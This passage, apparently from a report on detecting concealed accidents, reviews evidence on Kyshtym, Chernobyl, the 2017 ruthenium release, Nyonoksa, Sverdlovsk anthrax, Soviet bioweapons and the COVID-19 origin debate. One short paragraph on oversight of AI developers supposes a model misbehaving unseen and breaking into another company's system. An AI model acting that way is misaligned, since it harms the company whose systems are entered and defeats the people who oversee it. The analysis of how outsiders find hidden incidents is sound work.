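Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet geneticist living in exile in London, was the first to mention the accident publicly, in *New Scientist* in November 1976. He then looked for evidence in Soviet journals of radioecology, the study of how radioactive substances move through soil, water, plants and animals. Soran and Stillman (1982), in *An Analysis of the Alleged Kyshtym Disaster*, rejected his conclusion but summarised his reasoning. If a large contaminated area existed, Soviet scientists would have done fieldwork there, and the plants and animals in their papers would show roughly where it was. Medvedev concluded that buried waste had erupted like a volcano, contaminated probably more than a thousand square miles east of Kyshtym, and killed hundreds of people.

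He had some support from Lev Tumerman, a Soviet scientist who had emigrated to Israel. Tumerman had driven through the area in about 1960 and seen road signs telling drivers not to stop for the next 20 or 30 kilometres. There were no people or crops, and only the chimneys of the houses were left. Local people told him that a nuclear plant had exploded, but he carefully separated their account from what he had seen himself.

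Medvedev took his case to Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a nuclear research centre in Tennessee. Trabalka, Eyman and Auerbach (1979), in *Analysis of the 1957-58 Soviet Nuclear Accident*, began with the émigrés' stories and the CIA's reports, then reviewed more than 150 Soviet papers. Auerbach had explained the method to the NRC's commissioners that May, when the team had at least 115 papers. According to the transcript, the NRC's *Another Perspective of the 1958 Soviet Nuclear Accident* (1979), several details suggested an accident over a wide area rather than a set of experiments:

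- The soil held up to 3.4 millicuries of strontium-90 per square metre. Covering a plot 100 metres square at that level would take 34 curies, and Auerbach thought it unlikely that anyone would apply so much on purpose.
- The ecologists had collected 21 contaminated deer. Deer range widely, and these were presumably only part of a larger herd.
- Three contaminated lakes kept reappearing in the papers. The smallest covered about 4.5 square kilometres and the largest about 20.

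The team also compared levels of strontium-90 and caesium-137. Fission in a reactor produces the two isotopes in roughly equal amounts, measured by radioactivity. Each loses half its radioactivity in about 30 years, so their ratio hardly changes over time. But the Soviet studies of contaminated land reported over 100 times as much strontium as caesium. Either the ecologists were leaving caesium out of their papers or somebody had removed it from the material before the accident.

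In May 1979 Auerbach thought the isotopes ruled out Medvedev's explanation that an old waste store had vented its contents. Within about a year, he and his colleagues had found a way to reconcile the isotopes with that explanation. In *Analysis of the 1957-1958 Soviet Nuclear Accident*, Trabalka, Eyman and Auerbach (1980) estimated that the contaminated zone held between 100,000 and 1,000,000 curies of strontium-90. According to a later summary by Kabakchi and colleagues, they argued that the plant had probably extracted caesium by a process that left ammonium nitrate in the waste, and that a cooling failure could then have let a tank overheat until its nitrates exploded.

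Oak Ridge and Medvedev read the same literature, so their conclusions are not independent of each other. Oak Ridge contributed by turning his argument into quantities that other scientists could check.

### The case against a waste accident

Others who knew nuclear engineering well were unconvinced. In 1979 William Stratton and three colleagues, including Danny Stillman, published a critique in *Science*. The blog post *Soviet nuclear disasters* (2019) quotes their main arguments. They thought a steam explosion in a waste tank was very unlikely, because engineers knew exactly how much heat the waste would produce and could design reliable cooling. They suggested that fallout from Soviet bomb tests on Novaya Zemlya, more than a thousand miles to the north, had contaminated the area instead. They also doubted that such a large area could have been contaminated for over 20 years with only one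 person discussing it in detail.

The argument about cooling assumes that Mayak did what a competent plant could do. Bomb fallout does not explain the missing caesium, since a bomb produces at least as much caesium as strontium. By 1979 there were also witnesses besides Medvedev. Tumerman had described the empty land in letters to newspapers, and the CIA had released accounts from several other people. Twenty years of near silence was not very surprising in a country that punished people for revealing nuclear secrets.

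Soran and Stillman wrote their 1982 report at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, for the Department of Energy. They accepted that there was a contaminated area but denied that a waste accident had caused it. They assumed that Mayak resembled Hanford, the American plutonium complex in Washington State, because the Soviet Union had copied American technology. Hanford pumped river water through its reactors and returned it to the Columbia River. If Mayak did the same with the Techa River, the contamination would be far worse, because the Columbia carries roughly a thousand times as much water. A CIA source had reported that the Techa was highly radioactive as early as 1954, three years before the alleged accident.

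They explained the other evidence in a similar way. Acid fumes from the plant's chimney could have killed the trees. The authorities could have burned the villages to stop farmers from returning to a polluted river. The red dust could have been contaminated clay that blew off a dried-up waste pond. They acknowledged that ammonium nitrate in such a pond might have exploded, but they thought a series of minor incidents and years of sloppy practice were more likely than a disaster.

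Each explanation is possible on its own, but together they require several separate causes, when one explosion would be enough. Some also explain only part of the evidence. Acid rain, for example, could explain a dead forest but not strontium in a lake. *Russian Kyshtym incident*, an article in *Nuclear Safety*, rejected the acid-rain theory soon after Soran and Stillman published it. Stillman was an author of both the *Science* critique and the Los Alamos report, so a reader should not have treated them as two independent judgments against Medvedev.

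### What the Soviet admission confirmed

The records that the Soviet Union released from 1989 onwards showed that Medvedev had been right about the region, the approximate date and the exploding waste. His estimate of the contaminated area, a thousand square miles (2,600 square kilometres), was too low or too high depending on the threshold for contamination. Between 15,000 and 20,000 square kilometres had more than 0.1 curies per square kilometre, but only about 1,000 had more than 2 curies of strontium-90 per square kilometre, roughly the level at which the authorities moved people out.

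Oak Ridge's estimate of 100,000 to 1,000,000 curies of strontium-90 was also fairly accurate. Strontium-90 accounted for about 2.7% of the radioactivity, or 540,000 curies in the whole release and 54,000 in the cloud, so the range includes the total but is too high for the cloud alone. Oak Ridge also suggested that a cooling failure had led to a chemical explosion, which was very close to what had happened. Kabakchi and colleagues concluded that the Western hypotheses of a chemical explosion were essentially correct.

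The medical evidence does not support the claim of hundreds of deaths. According to data collected in Soviet times and summarised in *Soviet nuclear disasters*, the accident caused only 27 of the 1,426 solid cancers in the exposed population. Researchers had earlier searched Soviet medical journals and underground writing for signs of mass casualties, and reported in *Search of the Russian scientific literature* that they found only ordinary radiation overdoses from work or medical treatment. That finding pointed in the right direction, but it was weak evidence at the time because a censor would probably have removed any mention of mass casualties.

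Soran and Stillman, of Los Alamos, were right that discharges into the Techa River had caused pollution, but wrong to treat them as an alternative to the explosion. *Environmental contamination and assessment of doses from radiation releases* (Romanov, Kryshev and colleagues, 1998), which Trabalka co-wrote, listed both the discharges from 1949 to 1956 and the 1957 accident.

The ecology papers were useful because nobody had written them to reassure foreigners. Soviet officials, by contrast, had told visiting American regulators that they knew nothing of any accident. Soviet ecologists could leave out the place and cause of the contamination, but a paper on strontium in deer still had to describe the strontium and the animals. Working from these papers also required no assumption about how well Mayak's managers did their jobs, whereas Stratton and colleagues reasoned from what good engineers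 could achieve, and Soran and Stillman from how an American plant worked. But ecologists took years to publish enough papers for this kind of analysis, so it was useless as a warning.

### Chernobyl: quick detection, poor estimates of deaths

Foreigners discovered the Chernobyl accident within two days. On the morning of 28 April 1986, a radiation monitor at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, about 1,100 kilometres away, detected contamination on a worker's shoes. The staff suspected a leak at their own plant, but other Swedish stations were measuring the same material in the open air. Its isotopes pointed to a damaged reactor rather than a bomb, and the wind had come from the Soviet Union. Swedish diplomats asked Moscow for an explanation, and Soviet television announced the accident that evening.

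The CIA had no evidence of the accident before the Swedish disclosures, although the plant was in a region that NATO watched for signs of war. In a tentative first paper, *Implications of the Chernobyl Disaster*, its analysts wrote that this disturbed them. The reactor's power ran out of control during a test and destroyed it within seconds, so the Soviet authorities had no warning of a meltdown, but the analysts supposed that they might have had up to 24 hours' warning.

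The early statements about deaths varied enormously:

| Statement in the first weeks | Later record |
|---|---|
| Soviet government: two dead | Correct for the first night; 31 dead by mid-1987 |
| United Press International, a news agency: about 2,000 dead | Far too high |
| CIA's first paper: rumours of hundreds or thousands dead, "very uncertain" | The rumours were false |
| Western media in May: Moscow doctors expected many of 150 radiation patients to die | 29 people died of acute radiation sickness |

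A US government memo called the official toll of two "preposterous". There was good reason to distrust Soviet officials, who were still hiding Kyshtym. But if they would have announced a low number whatever the truth was, their announcement is not evidence either way, so it does not make a high number more likely. An analyst would then have to estimate the toll from what was known about the accident. It happened at night, when about 600 people were on the site, and the nearest town was some three kilometres away. Acute radiation sickness usually takes weeks to kill. Even an analyst who did not trust Moscow at all would therefore have found two thousand deaths within three days very hard to explain.

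The official figure was still misleading if taken as the final toll. Firefighters and plant workers died of radiation sickness over the following weeks. Deaths from cancer would come much later, and nobody can count them directly.

### What the CIA had learned by 1987

Satellites let the CIA check some Soviet statements about Chernobyl, though not always immediately. On 12 May 1986 Soviet media reported that the fire was out. The CIA's *USSR* (1986), part of a daily brief for senior officials, noted that two days of cloud had made this impossible to confirm. When the Soviet authorities announced that Chernobyl's first reactor had restarted on 1 October, the CIA confirmed it from a Landsat image taken five days later. Further images showed at least two unannounced shutdowns, but the analysts could not tell whether these were breakdowns or part of a planned equipment check.

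The CIA's paper of August 1987 correctly identified the reactor's main flaws: the effect of steam, the control rods and the lack of full containment. It was also right that the Soviet Union would keep its other RBMKs running because it needed the electricity. But the analysts had much more information than before the accident, including the Soviet delegation's detailed report to the IAEA in Vienna. Like the delegation, they put the immediate blame on the operators. The IAEA's 1992 revision gave much more weight to the design.

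Their count of 31 known deaths was sound, and they separately estimated that future cancers would cause up to 10,000 extra deaths in the European part of the Soviet Union over 70 years, and up to 4,000 elsewhere in Europe. In 2006 the World Health Organization projected about 9,000 deaths in the most affected parts of Belarus, Ukraine and Russia. The similar figures only weakly support each other, since both come from multiplying estimated doses by an assumed risk per dose. Nobody has counted these deaths, and most would be undetectable among the many cancer deaths from other causes.

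Other judgements were too optimistic. The CIA expected the effect on Soviet farming to be too small to measure and saw no evidence of health-threatening damage to farmland beyond the immediate area. But radioactive iodine in milk later caused thousands of thyroid cancers among people exposed as children. The agency also expected only minor disruption to the nuclear industry through 1990, and had earlier forecast that construction delays would hold the industry back more than the disaster would. In both forecasts it missed the political reaction. Public opposition grew, and in 1990 Ukraine's parliament imposed a moratorium on new reactors.

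### The ruthenium cloud of 2017

In late September and early October 2017, monitoring stations across Europe found ruthenium-106 in the air. Reactors produce this isotope, and it does not occur naturally in measurable amounts. The levels were harmless, but no government had reported an accident.

A monitoring station draws air through a filter, often for several days, and then measures the radioactivity of the dust. One reading shows only that contaminated air passed at some point during that time. To find the source, scientists at the French nuclear safety institute IRSN and elsewhere combined hundreds of readings with weather records. For each possible source, a model of the winds gives the concentration that a station should measure for every unit released at a given time. Let c_i be reading i, q_t the unknown amount released at time t, and H_it the concentration predicted for each unit.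 Then

c_i = Σ_t H_it q_t

The scientists look for the non-negative amounts q_t that best fit the readings, then repeat this for other places and compare the fits. A reading of zero at a station also helps, because it makes a place less likely to be the source if the wind would have carried material from there to the station.

The best fits placed the source in the southern Urals and put the release at 100 to 300 terabecquerels (a terabecquerel is a trillion decays a second). Later modelling suggested that the source was Mayak itself, with about 250 terabecquerels (some 7,000 curies) released around 26 September. This was about one three-hundredth of the radioactivity in the 1957 cloud. Russia's own weather service had recorded high levels of ruthenium near Mayak.

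The material also indicated that the release came from a plant that reprocesses used fuel. The stations found almost nothing except ruthenium, which becomes volatile in some stages of reprocessing, whereas a reactor accident would also have released iodine and caesium. The ruthenium included traces of ruthenium-103, which loses half its radioactivity every 39 days, compared with about a year for ruthenium-106. Researchers led by Olivier Masson of IRSN used the ratio of the two isotopes to estimate that the fuel had left a reactor only about two years earlier, which is unusually recent for reprocessing. They suggested that the plant might have been making a radioactive source for a physics experiment in Italy. This is a plausible guess, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for the region where the release happened.

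Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear company, denied there had been an accident at Mayak. A Russian commission proposed that the ruthenium came from a satellite that had burned up in the atmosphere, but the IAEA knew of no satellite containing ruthenium that had done so at the time. The measurements were also hard to reconcile with material falling from a great height.

### The explosion at Nyonoksa

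On 8 August 2019, an explosion occurred at a Russian navy test range near Nyonoksa, on the White Sea. The defence ministry blamed a liquid-fuelled engine and reported normal radiation levels. But the nearby city of Severodvinsk published readings showing a brief rise, and Russia's weather service later put the peak at up to 16 times the usual level. Rosatom acknowledged that five of its employees had died while working on what it called an isotope power source.

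Researchers at the Middlebury Institute in California used commercial satellite images and ship-tracking signals to find that the *Serebryanka*, a ship that carries nuclear fuel and waste, was close to the test range on the day of the explosion. The ship had earlier operated near another test site for the Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile. Its presence was evidence of a test or recovery of the missile, but a nuclear transport ship could have been there for other reasons.

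Better evidence came from the Russian weather service, which published a list of isotopes found in the air at Severodvinsk. One was barium-139, which loses half its radioactivity every 83 minutes, so less than a hundred-thousandth remains after a day. A reactor would release noticeable amounts of barium-139, but an ordinary isotope power source, which gets its heat from slow decay, would not. In October an American official told the United Nations that a nuclear reaction had occurred while Russia was recovering one of the missiles from the sea.

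Several Russian stations in the international network that monitors nuclear tests stopped sending data in the days after the explosion. This looked suspicious because the stations lay where the material might have drifted, and other countries would normally have had access to their readings. But outsiders couldn't tell from the outage what the readings were, and the isotopes had already given them stronger evidence.

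### From an accident to the practices behind it

Physical traces can be strong evidence of an accident because a safe plant is unlikely to produce them, and a government cannot remove them once they cross a border. In the best cases, observers can also use them to work out where and when the accident happened and what kind of material was released. They are less useful when a release is small or stays on the site. Monitors in Sweden would not have detected a near miss at Chernobyl, or a fire that the operators put out before it reached the reactor.

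AI developers are harder to observe in this way because a model that misbehaves on its developer's own computers leaves no trace outside. A model that breaks into another company's system leaves a trace there only if that company keeps records.

Even a clear trace does not explain how an organisation works. Outside observers could tell from the strontium in Soviet lakes that something had scattered nuclear waste over a large area, but not that Mayak's managers had turned off a tank's cooling and relied on a mistaken calculation for a year. The ruthenium readings also don't show whether people at the plant had ignored a warning or followed a procedure that everyone thought safe.

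An accident is still some evidence of carelessness. In the earlier invented example, careless labs have a serious accident one year in five and careful ones one year in twenty. Proof of an accident in a given year therefore has a likelihood ratio of 4, which raises the probability that a lab is careless from 30% to 63%. A second air filter that detects the same accident leaves the estimate at 63%, but evidence that managers knew of the fault and did nothing could raise it much further.

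## Biological laboratories: leaks, alleged leaks and biosafety warnings

Outsiders can trace radioactive fallout to a reactor or bomb because some isotopes have no other source. Germs are harder to trace because most of those that laboratories study also naturally infect animals or people, so an outbreak near a laboratory may be an accident or a coincidence. Outsiders took 15 years to determine which it was in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, and they have not yet determined this for Wuhan, where the COVID-19 pandemic began.

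### The anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979 at least 66 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city of 1.2 million in the Urals. Anthrax mainly affects grazing animals, but people can catch it by touching infected animals, eating their meat or, most dangerously, breathing in the bacterium's spores. The army had a microbiology facility, Compound 19, in the south of the city. The Soviet Union was a party to the Biological Weapons Convention, which had banned such weapons since 1975.

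Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. In 1988, Soviet physicians visiting the United States reported 96 cases, 79 in the gut and 17 on the skin. Sixty-four people died, all of them gut cases. The physicians traced the cases to sick livestock south of the city. This explanation seemed plausible because anthrax had been present among the region's animals since before the revolution.

*U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) collects the declassified American reports. In October 1979 the CIA had an émigré's account of 40 to 60 deaths but did not think the evidence was enough to blame a weapons store. After newspapers took up the story, analysts went back to satellite images and intercepted messages from the spring of 1979. They found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, and learned that the defence minister had visited the city.

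The Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* put a "high probability" on an active weapons programme at the site, a view most of the agencies shared by March 1980. The committee reasoned that so many deaths implied more anthrax than vaccine research would need, and that Soviet officials normally announced natural epidemics but had kept quiet about this one. The State Department agreed that weapons stocks were involved but saw too little evidence that the facility was still producing them.

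The agencies were right about the accident, but some of their supporting evidence was wrong. A CIA memorandum from about 1980 cited the almost exclusive use of soldiers to deal with the outbreak. Investigators who later interviewed people in the city found that civilian doctors and officials had run the response and that soldiers had taken little or no part. Early press reports of an explosion and a thousand deaths were also mistaken.

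### Why some Western scientists accepted the Soviet account

The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, to look at the evidence. In an interview, Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak*, he explained why he had doubted that an airborne leak caused the outbreak. Textbooks gave anthrax an incubation time of five to seven days, but people in Sverdlovsk had fallen ill over six weeks. That seemed to fit bad meat, which can sit in a refrigerator, better than a cloud of spores, which passes within hours.

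Meselson had other reasons to take the meat explanation seriously. An American physicist living in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing unusual. The same intelligence agencies were also accusing Soviet allies of spraying a toxin called "yellow rain" in South-East Asia, a charge he helped discredit. In 1988 he called the meat explanation "completely plausible and consistent" with what scientists knew about anthrax, and the next year he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported it. He now says that he had no firm belief either way and mainly wanted permission to visit the city.

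His main argument rested on the mistaken belief that a single cloud was very unlikely to produce new cases after six weeks. Experiments on monkeys in the 1950s had shown that spores can survive in the lungs for many weeks, with incubation times of up to about 90 days, so the length of the outbreak was poor evidence against a cloud. The CIA's analysts also had trouble explaining the late cases, and supposed that people first inhaled spores and later ate meat from animals that the cloud had infected. The physicist's account was weak evidence either way, because a visitor to a city of more than a million people could easily miss an outbreak of fewer than a hundred cases.

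### Mapping the victims against the wind

After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson and a team of American and Russian researchers went to Sverdlovsk in 1992 and 1993. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the team reconstructed the cases from gravestones, pathologists' notes, interviews with survivors and the relatives of 43 victims, and a government list of 68 dead, whose families were due compensation (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994, *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*).

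The investigators were able to establish where 66 patients lived and worked, and plotted where each had probably been during the day in the first week of April. Fifty-seven of these locations were in a strip about four kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Three more patients lived in the strip but worked outside it. Beyond the city, anthrax had killed livestock in six villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

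Five of the patients from outside the strip had attended army reserve classes at a base next to Compound 19, which helped to date the leak. The classes began on Monday 2 April, and the reservists went home each evening. The first recorded patient fell ill on 4 April. Readings from the city's airport showed that between those dates the wind blew along the strip only on 2 April, from four in the morning until seven in the evening. Over the rest of the month, it came from that direction in fewer than 2% of readings.

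The team then compared the map with a standard model of a drifting cloud, which gives the dose at ground level as

D = Q / (π u σ_y σ_z) × exp(−y² / 2σ_y²) × exp(−h² / 2σ_z²)

Here Q is the number of spores released, u is the wind speed, y is the distance to one side of the cloud's centre line and h is the height of the release. The cloud's sideways and vertical spread, σ_y and σ_z, grow with distance. The predicted cloud was long and narrow, like the strip of victims. The model also provided an answer to a Russian objection that a leak should have struck hardest next to the compound. Between 300 metres and three kilometres downwind, the dose on the centre line falls by a factor of 40. But the cloud widens and reaches more people, so the total dose across its width falls only by a factor of four.

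Contaminated meat could not easily have produced this pattern, because there was no reason for the people who ate it to be clustered along the wind's path. Autopsies by Russian pathologists had separately shown damage typical of inhaled anthrax. President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, said in May 1992 that the KGB had admitted a military cause. Other Russian officials kept denying it, but the evidence from the map did not depend on an official admission.

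Some of this evidence was available much earlier. In 1980 Meselson noticed that four villages named in a Soviet veterinary article lay in a straight line, though he thought a highway might explain it. Soviet airports also reported their weather internationally. An analyst who compared the line of villages with the weather reports could have made a reasonable case for a cloud from Compound 19. But establishing where the human victims had been, and the day of the release, required people to go door to door in a closed city.

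The amount released is still in dispute. About 2% of the workers in one factory building, 2.8 kilometres downwind, had died, and Meselson and colleagues used this death rate to estimate the release. They calculated that the compound released about four billion spores (a few milligrams) under one set of assumptions about how many spores it takes to kill, and about 150 times as many (nearly a gram) under another. In 1986 the US Defense Intelligence Agency had estimated up to ten kilograms, at least ten thousand times more than either figure. William Patrick, a veteran of the American weapons programme, said that he and other experts "hooted" at the smaller figures.

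The disagreement matters because American agencies had inferred an illegal weapons programme from the quantity released. If the release was under a gram, it could have come from permitted vaccine work, and the quantity would not support their inference, even though the programme existed.

### What defectors and visitors found

In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a research institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. He described Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that developed biological weapons and used genetic engineering to create new ones. According to The Irish Times' *Revealed secret Soviet plans for biological weapons*, officials were cautious about his information at first because they knew little about him. In 1992 Biopreparat's deputy director, Kanatjan Alibekov, defected to the United States and confirmed Pasechnik's account.

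Western agencies had suspected for years that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme but had not grasped its size. Wampler and Blanton judge that even the Reagan administration's accusations understated it. Slides published in 2019 by CISSM, a security research centre at the University of Maryland, list about 45 Biopreparat facilities, besides those of the armed forces and the agriculture ministry. Scientists in the programme had made anthrax and plague bacteria that resisted several antibiotics. Satellites could not reveal this work, since fermenters for weapons and for vaccines look much alike even from inside the building.

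A source on the staff might not have known either. Most workers heard a cover story, either that the institute did civilian work or that it did secret work on defence against biological attack. At Vector, a virus institute in Siberia, 30 of 4,200 employees were cleared to know the real purpose, although many others presumably guessed. Zilinskas (2016) notes in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that even Biopreparat's managers did not learn how the top leadership made its decisions, and that the official records remain secret.

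Officials also deceived each other. Hoffman (2010) published internal papers from the months after Pasechnik's defection in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*. In January 1990 the foreign ministry proposed exchanging some information with the Americans, but withdrew the idea after the defence minister objected that it would contradict all previous denials. In May the Politburo member responsible for arms production gave Mikhail Gorbachev a highly selective account of the programme. Western leaders who questioned Gorbachev were therefore asking someone who had unreliable information and reasons to lie.

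In January 1991 a British and American team visited four Biopreparat institutes. David Kelly, a British weapons inspector, recounted the visits in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002). Long negotiations over the terms had given the hosts time to clean up and prepare their stories. At Obolensk, near Moscow, officials cited quarantine rules to keep the visitors out of the plague laboratories. At Vector, technicians admitted to smallpox research, and their superiors then contradicted them. At Pasechnik's old institute, the hosts said special milling machines were for grinding salt.

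The visitors left more suspicious than when they arrived, partly because Pasechnik had told them what each site was for. Without his account, they might have found it much harder to dismiss the story about salt. On further visits in 1993 and 1994, teams found large production plants in hardened buildings, chambers for testing aerosols and space for weapon-filling lines. Russia never let the teams into its military biological sites, and the process had collapsed by 1996.

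In December 1991, Soviet inspectors toured American sites and saw derelict filling lines and storage bunkers from the programme that President Nixon had ended in 1969. They declared that the United States was keeping a weapons capability in reserve. Kelly thought this was an obvious attempt to match the Western accusations. Some of the inspectors may also have believed it, since their own government would have kept such a reserve.

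Defectors can be wrong too. Alibekov later claimed that the Soviet Union had developed a biological warhead for the SS-18, a large intercontinental missile. According to CISSM, he had not mentioned this in his debriefings, and American intelligence does not believe the weapon existed.

### What the Wuhan cables said

The first known cases of COVID-19 appeared in Wuhan, a Chinese city of about 11 million, in December 2019. The Wuhan Institute of Virology had spent years studying bat coronaviruses, including relatives of the virus that caused the SARS epidemic of 2002 to 2004. It also had China's first laboratory at biosafety level 4, the strictest of four standards for containing germs. *Summary on China's Bio-safety Protection Level 4 (P4) laboratory* (Chen, 2017) traces the laboratory to a 2003 agreement with France.

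American diplomats visited the new laboratory in late 2017 and early 2018. The cable they sent from Beijing on 19 January 2018, the State Department's *China Opens First Bio Safety Level 4 Laboratory* (2018), reported that the laboratory had "a serious shortage of appropriately trained technicians and investigators needed to safely operate" it. The diplomats heard this from people they met there, who said they would welcome more foreign help. A university in Texas was reportedly already training technicians.

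The diplomats discussed the shortage mainly as a limit on how much research the laboratory could do. They wrote as much about unclear government rules, such as the institute having permission to study Ebola but not to import it. The diplomats reported no accident or breach of procedure, and they praised the institute's work on bat viruses as important for predicting future outbreaks.

The cable became famous in April 2020 through a Washington Post column, *State Department cables warned of safety issues at Wuhan lab* (Rogin, 2020). Rogin quoted the sentence about staff accurately and reported that the diplomats wanted more American support for the laboratory. But he also wrote that the cable warned that the research itself risked a new pandemic. In the cable, the danger comes from bat viruses, and the research is a way to prepare for it. An unnamed official told him that the cable was "a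 warning shot". That may have been the intention, but a reader in 2018 could easily have taken it for a request for training funds. When the State Department released the cable in July 2020, CNN (2020) noted that politicians had already used the leaked contents to support unproven allegations of an escape.

The staff shortage is weak evidence of carelessness. Almost any country's first level 4 laboratory would lack experienced people, however careful its managers were. If 90% of careless new laboratories and 80% of careful ones had such a shortage (invented figures), the likelihood ratio would be about 1.1. If anything, a careful laboratory would tell foreign diplomats about the shortage. Officials also reread this cable because a pandemic had started nearby, so it has the same selection problem as the KGB's letter about Chernobyl.

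The shortage also concerned a laboratory where the institute did little of its coronavirus work. U.S. Right to Know, an advocacy group that obtained the cable without redactions, raises a more relevant worry in *Wuhan lab denied BSL4 access for SARS work without clear reasoning*. It reports that the authorities had refused Shi Zhengli, who led the coronavirus research, permission to study SARS in the level 4 laboratory. Meanwhile, the institute's biosafety committee allowed work on bat coronaviruses at level 2, unless it involved animals. Level 2 is the standard for moderately dangerous germs and offers much less protection against breathing them in than higher levels do. This is evidence about the institute's precautions, but it does not show that anyone there caught or released the pandemic virus.

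### What the intelligence agencies concluded

Intelligence agencies have disagreed about the origin since 2021:

| Body | More likely origin | Stated confidence | When made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National Intelligence Council and four agencies | Natural exposure to an infected animal | Low | 2021; position unchanged in 2023 |
| FBI | Laboratory | Moderate | 2021, without its name; confirmed in 2023 |
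| US Department of Energy | Laboratory | Low | 2023 |
| CIA | Research-related | Low | January 2025; previously undecided |
| BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service | Laboratory, with a probability of 80–95% | None published | March 2025, in the German press; the estimate dates from 2020 |

The American agencies agreed that China had not developed the virus as a weapon. The CIA changed its view based on a fresh look at intelligence it already had, and said that a natural origin remained plausible. The German figure is a probability rather than a confidence level. It looks much firmer than the others, but an agency could give the same figure with low confidence. German reporters said that the BND had drawn on public data and material from a secret operation, but the service has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell how much of it the Americans lacked.

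Counting agencies is a poor way to settle the question because they share much of their information, so four agencies that agree are not four independent sources. The Department of Energy and the FBI reached the same conclusion for different reasons. That might make their agreement stronger evidence, or it might mean that each found the other's argument unconvincing.

### The case for a natural origin

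SARS is a precedent for this explanation. The SARS virus came from bats, and within months of identifying it, scientists found it in civets and a raccoon dog at a market in southern China. Traders in Wuhan also sold live raccoon dogs and other susceptible mammals, including at the Huanan seafood market, where doctors noticed the first cluster of COVID-19 cases.

In 2022 a team led by the biologist Michael Worobey plotted the homes of 155 people who had fallen ill in December 2019. The homes clustered around the market, including those of patients with no known link to it. Chinese investigators had found traces of the virus on surfaces in the market, especially in the part where traders sold live mammals. Other scientists later found raccoon dog genetic material in some of the same samples. Two early lineages of the virus also had links to the market, which some researchers take as a sign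 that it passed from animals to people at least twice. A correction to their calculations greatly weakened the statistical support for that claim.

This map is less conclusive than the one from Sverdlovsk because nobody can check it against evidence as independent as the wind direction, and because doctors may have found more cases near the market by looking there. Worobey's team replied that this bias would not explain why patients without a link to the market lived so close to it. No one has found an infected animal, but the traders' live mammals were gone before investigators could test them. The biologist Jesse Bloom found that samples with more raccoon dog material did not tend to contain more of the virus. But investigators began collecting those samples in January 2020, weeks after people had started spreading the virus there, so the samples are poor evidence of whether animals infected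 people.

People who favour a laboratory origin usually start with the location. Wuhan has less than 1% of China's population, and few cities anywhere had such a large programme on SARS-like viruses. But a virus from the wildlife trade would be most likely to spread and be noticed in a big city with live-animal markets. If 20 cities fit that description equally well, an outbreak in Wuhan would be 20 times as likely after a leak there as after a natural infection. The same reasoning applied to the market favours a natural origin, because after a leak the first noticed cluster could have appeared in any of hundreds of crowded places in Wuhan, only a handful of which sold live wild mammals.

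In a 2018 research proposal, the institute and American partners suggested adding a feature to bat coronaviruses that the pandemic virus has and its closest known relatives lack. The US defence research agency rejected the proposal, and no public evidence shows that anyone did the work. No one has shown that the institute had the pandemic virus, or one close enough to turn into it, before the outbreak. The institute denies that it did, but has not let outsiders examine its records.

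In June 2025 an expert group advising the World Health Organization concluded that the weight of the available evidence favoured a natural origin for Covid-19. The group could not rule out a laboratory leak, because China had not supplied the laboratory records it had asked for. China's secrecy does little to favour either explanation, because a leak would have embarrassed officials, but they also had reason to hide a poorly regulated trade in wild animals.

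### A shutdown inferred from mobile phones

In May 2020 NBC News reported on an analysis of commercial location data from phones in and around the institute. Its anonymous authors found no phone activity in a high-security part of the site from 7 to 24 October 2019. They suggested that a "hazardous event" had closed it.

Firms that sell location data collect it from apps on some phones and miss most people, and phone companies did not supply a full record of who was in the building. How unusual an 18-day gap is depends on how often phones in the sample normally appeared there. If sightings occur independently and average one a week, the chance of none in a given 18-day period is e^(−18/7), or about 8%, and an analyst who searched a whole year would expect to find about four gaps at least that long. If sightings average one every two days, such a gap would occur only about once in 45 years.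 Even then, an expired app permission or one employee's new phone could explain it as well as an accident could. China's week-long national holiday also ended on 7 October.

Other parts of the analysis failed simpler checks. The Daily Beast reported that a training event the authors thought the institute had cancelled in November had taken place, and that participants had posted pictures of it. Satellite images also did not support the authors' suggestion that there were roadblocks.

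On 9 May 2020 David Stilwell, then assistant secretary of state for East Asia, sent the story to colleagues as "just another piece of evidence" against the institute, according to emails that the State Department (2023) released. He added that the analysis "needs to be validated", but also said he would bet his firstborn that the virus had come from there. Unchecked claims can easily accumulate this way, because each one makes the next seem to need less checking.

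### A disputed reading of Communist Party documents

In October 2022, Republican staff of the US Senate's health committee concluded that a research-related incident was the most likely origin of the Covid-19 pandemic. One of them, Toy Reid, had studied reports posted on the Wuhan Institute of Virology's website by its Communist Party branches. ProPublica and Vanity Fair described his interpretation of the reports in a joint article.

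In a report from 12 November 2019, the branch at the level 4 laboratory compared opening stored test tubes of virus to opening Pandora's box and praised members who rushed to the front line. Reid read the passage as hinting at real emergencies. A week later, a senior safety official from the Chinese Academy of Sciences told a meeting at the institute about a "complex and grave situation" in safety work and passed on instructions from the leadership. Reid thought this might be a response to an accident.

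Many readers of Chinese objected that the first passage praised staff for facing everyday risks, and that the second used a stock phrase at a routine safety training session. Chinese verbs have no tense, so a translator must judge from context whether a sentence describes a past event or what happens in general. ProPublica then consulted three translators. All three found Reid's version plausible and the original ambiguous, but two would have translated it as a description of daily dangers.

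Even if Reid's translation is right, the conclusion needs more support. Party branches have to write such reports regularly and are expected to show dedication in the face of difficulty. To estimate the likelihood ratio, an analyst would collect reports from the same month by other institutes of the Academy and count how many used similar language. If nearly all did, we can learn nothing about Wuhan from the wording. The passage also came from the level 4 laboratory, so an accident there need not have involved a coronavirus.

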